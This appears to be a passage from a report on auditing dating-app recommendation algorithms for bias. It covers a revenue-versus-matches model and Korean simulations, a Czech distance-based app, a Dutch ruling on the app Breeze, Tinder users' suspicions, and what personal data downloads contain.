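The regression gives a ratio of only 10.2 because it compares men and women with the same attractiveness score. Women's average score was 3.69 and men's was 1.93. At 64% more recommendations per point, that difference multiplies women's recommendations by about 2.4. Multiplying 10.2 by 2.4 gives about 24, close to the ratio in the raw counts. The regression therefore attributes part of the gender gap to attractiveness. An auditor with access to a company's records should report the gap both before and after such adjustments, because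 adjusting for a characteristic that differs by gender can remove part of the effect under study.

### When it pays to recommend popular people

Celdir also built a mathematical model of a platform that earns money whenever someone sends a message. It divides women into a popular and a less popular group. A match with a popular woman is worth more to a man by an amount q, but she also tends to have better alternatives. The parameter α measures how much this raises her standards, and r is the cost of sending a message. If women don't receive so many messages that they become choosier, the chances that a man will write are:

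popular woman: (2q + 1)(1 − αq)/4 − r

less popular woman: 1/4 − r

The factor (2q + 1) reflects the greater value of the match, and (1 − αq) reflects the greater risk of rejection. With q = 0.4 and α = 0.5, their product is 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, so men write to popular women more often and the platform earns more by recommending them. With q = 0.8 and α = 0.9, the product is 2.6 × 0.28 = 0.73. Men regard popular women as out of reach, and the platform earns more by recommending the others. The better choice for the platform changes when the product equals 1, which happens at α = 2/(2q + 1).

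To see what this might mean in practice, Celdir trained a model on the Korean records to predict who would open, write to and accept whom, then simulated 15 months of recommendations under three rules. "Popular" users here are those with an above-average attractiveness score for their gender.

| Simulated result | Random recommendations | Maximising revenue | Maximising matches |
|---|---|---|---|
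| Popular women among women recommended | 45% | 69% | 52% |
| Popular men among men recommended | 43% | 68% | 66% |
| Matches from recommending women to men | 35,887 | 81,295 | 111,845 |
| Matches from recommending men to women | 16,316 | 44,793 | 45,443 |

Maximising revenue favoured popular people of both genders. Maximising matches greatly reduced the bias against less popular women but hardly changed the bias against less popular men. Celdir attributes this difference to selectivity. Popular women were 70% more selective than other women in sending and accepting messages, while popular men were only 19% more selective than other men. Recommending popular women more often therefore produced many messages but relatively few matches.

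Celdir and colleagues conclude that some bias towards popular users can benefit both the company and its members, since random recommendations produced far fewer matches. But the random recommendations differed from the others in personalisation as well as popularity bias. Both maximising rules were based on how particular pairs were likely to respond to each other, while the random rule took no account of anyone's tastes. A personalised rule that gave popular and less popular people equal exposure might keep much of the benefit. The simulations didn't test such a rule, so they can't show how many matches depend on the bias itself.

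### Two Czech cities and an app that matched by distance

Attention can be very unequal even if an app doesn't rank people by popularity. Topinkova and Diviak (2025), in *It takes two to tango*, studied July 2017 records from a Czech app that showed users the nearest people first and, according to the company, used no other matching algorithm.

In Prague, half of the 2,321 users received three or fewer expressions of interest, but one received 418. To check whether chance could explain this concentration, the researchers simulated 1,000 networks in which everyone sent the same number of swipes to random people of the other gender in the same city. None of the networks was as unequal as the real one.

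This suggests that users' own tastes can concentrate attention on a few people, but location may account for some of that concentration. The simulations allowed anyone to reach anyone in the city, whereas the app favoured people nearby, so someone in the centre may have appeared to more users than someone on the outskirts. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of which profiles each person saw. They also had to rely on the company's account of the algorithm.

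Women received far more interest than men in both Prague and Brno, although individual men were only somewhat more active.

| Average per user | Prague | Brno |
|---|---|---|
| Swipes sent by men | 16.5 | 9.0 |
| Swipes sent by women | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| Swipes received by women | 52.7 | 35.2 |
| Swipes received by men | 4.2 | 1.6 |

The square of the gender ratio again explains most of the difference. There were about three men per woman in Prague and four in Brno. If everyone had sent the same number of swipes, women would have received about 9 times as many as men in Prague and 15 times as many in Brno. The actual ratios were about 12 and 22.

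Topinkova and Diviak tried to allow for the shortage of women by dividing each person's total by the number of users of the other gender. This lowers the ratios to about 4 and 6 but removes only part of the imbalance. With three men per woman and equal activity, women would still score three times as high as men on the adjusted measure.

The researchers treated the cities as separate markets because users were likely to see and meet only people nearby. The gender figures support that choice, since men were 64% of the app's users overall but 75% in Prague and 80% in Brno. An auditor who used the national figure to estimate either city's eligible pool would have expected far too many women.

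They also tried to remove bots, which often pose as attractive young women. They excluded any woman's account that had received at least 30 expressions of interest and accepted them all, which removed 49 accounts in Prague and 5 in Brno. The Prague data included only about 580 women, so 49 bots could noticeably inflate a count of women's profiles. The minimum of 30 avoids excluding real women who accepted everyone because only a few people had approached them, but the rule misses bots that sometimes refuse. An outside auditor can't apply it, because a test account doesn't reveal how other accounts respond to strangers.

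### A company that suspected its own algorithm

Even the company that runs a dating app may be unable to test it for some kinds of bias. Breeze, a Dutch app, shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. When the company surveyed its users, they complained of seeing too little ethnic diversity. Breeze suspected that its algorithm was showing white people more often than others, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could intervene.

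In September 2023 the Institute, whose decisions are advisory, answered that Breeze was required, not just allowed, to prevent the discrimination. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) examine its reasoning in *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps*. Breeze favoured pairs with a high "match percentage", the estimated chance that both people would like each other. Most users were white, and Breeze and the Institute assumed that people tend to prefer partners of their own ethnicity, so non-white users would have lower match percentages and appear less often. The conclusion is plausible, but it rested on assumptions rather than a count of how often Breeze had shown each group.

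Breeze couldn't easily make such a count because its matching system had no data on ethnicity. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits companies from processing such data. Companies can ask users for explicit consent, but those who agree may not be typical. The EU's AI Act lets developers of "high-risk" systems use ethnicity data to correct bias, but dating apps are not on the high-risk list.

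A gender test would be much easier because dating-app companies already ask users for their gender and can see every stage where a gap could arise.

The Institute found no direct discrimination, because Breeze's algorithm had no access to ethnicity or photos. It found indirect discrimination, which Dutch law defines as an apparently neutral practice that particularly affects a protected group, including one defined by sex or race. Indirect discrimination can still be legal if it serves a legitimate aim and the method is appropriate and necessary. Breeze offered no such justification and the Institute didn't consider one, so the Institute didn't decide whether the algorithm was illegal.

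De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have been able to justify it. The hardest part would be showing that no other workable method could produce matches with less harm to non-white users. Simulations like the Korean ones could help if they included personalised alternatives.

The Institute also held that users are allowed to have ethnic preferences but that Breeze must not amplify them. It's unclear whether an app is allowed to reproduce preferences without amplifying them. Suppose people like one group's profiles 10% of the time and another's 8%. An app that showed the second group's profiles 20% less often would roughly reproduce the difference. An app that put that whole group at the back of every queue would amplify it.

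Demographic parity requires equal average exposure for both groups. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius give an example where that seems too strict. If members of one minority find partners quickly and leave, the app will show them less often than a minority whose members date for longer, although neither group has suffered. Conditional demographic parity avoids this by comparing people with the same level of activity. But each added condition splits users into smaller groups, which makes real differences harder to detect.

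One possible remedy is to make every recommendation mutual, so that if A sees B, B also sees A. Someone who views ten profiles a day would then appear to only ten people, which limits the exposure of popular users. This wouldn't guarantee that the least popular users get any recommendations. Also, if a platform for men and women seeking each other had five men per woman, men would see only a fifth as many profiles as women on average.

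### What Tinder users suspect

Users notice things that researchers may not think to test, but they can rarely identify the cause. *When the "Matchmaker" Does Not Have Your Interest at Heart* (2024) draws on 7,043 reviews and interviews with 30 Tinder users. People described damage to their self-esteem, lost chances of a relationship, and an app that misrepresented or marginalised some identities. Many of their suspicions fit what the researchers call the "conflict of interest" theory, that Tinder promises to find people a partner but earns more if they keep looking. Users suspected Tinder of limiting who saw their profiles, manipulating their matches and recommending many people who would never match with them.

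The reviews and interviews document these beliefs, not Tinder's behaviour. A user who stops getting matches can't tell whether the app has hidden the profile, other people have lost interest, or fewer people nearby are using the app. People with strong feelings are also over-represented among reviewers, so even 7,043 reviews can't show how common an experience is.

The Korean simulations offer some support for a milder version of the theory. Maximising revenue produced about 20% fewer matches than maximising matches did. Nearly all of the loss came from recommendations of women to men, where matches fell by 27%, compared with 1% for recommendations of men to women. Revenue and matches conflicted even though the platform did not deliberately hide profiles, because it earned money from messages whether or not anyone accepted them.

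Users' beliefs about an algorithm can also change what it does. In *Tinder Will Know You Are A 6*, Abel, Pei and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 users, who acted on different explanations of how Tinder works and held them with varying confidence. In a survey described in the lecture slides *Algorithmic Matchmaking*, 85% of users reported some strategy, such as rejecting a profile they liked or setting filters wider than they wanted. If an app learns from swipes, these tactics give it misleading information. Audit participants may also have theories about the algorithm, which is another reason to give them a fixed rule for swiping.

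### What a personal data download contains

Users can ask for a copy of the data an app holds about them, but it may not reveal which profiles the app has shown them. Tinder says its download may include profile details, preferences, messages, purchases, technical data and "swipe and match activity". That list doesn't mention the profiles shown to the user, or how often other people saw the user's own profile. Tinder also leaves out information that could affect someone else's privacy or safety, which could rule out details of the people a user swiped on.

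The likes and passes in the swipe data add up to almost the exact number of profiles a user has seen. If the download contains both totals, an auditor could still use them to check a tester's count. The totals would supply only the denominator of the shown share, because they aren't broken down by gender.

Volunteers could fill that gap by recording their screens as they swipe on their own accounts. This requires no fictitious profiles, and the accounts would pass any identity check, but the recordings would capture the names and photos of people who had not agreed to take part. Volunteers could avoid this by noting only each profile's listed gender and its place in the queue.
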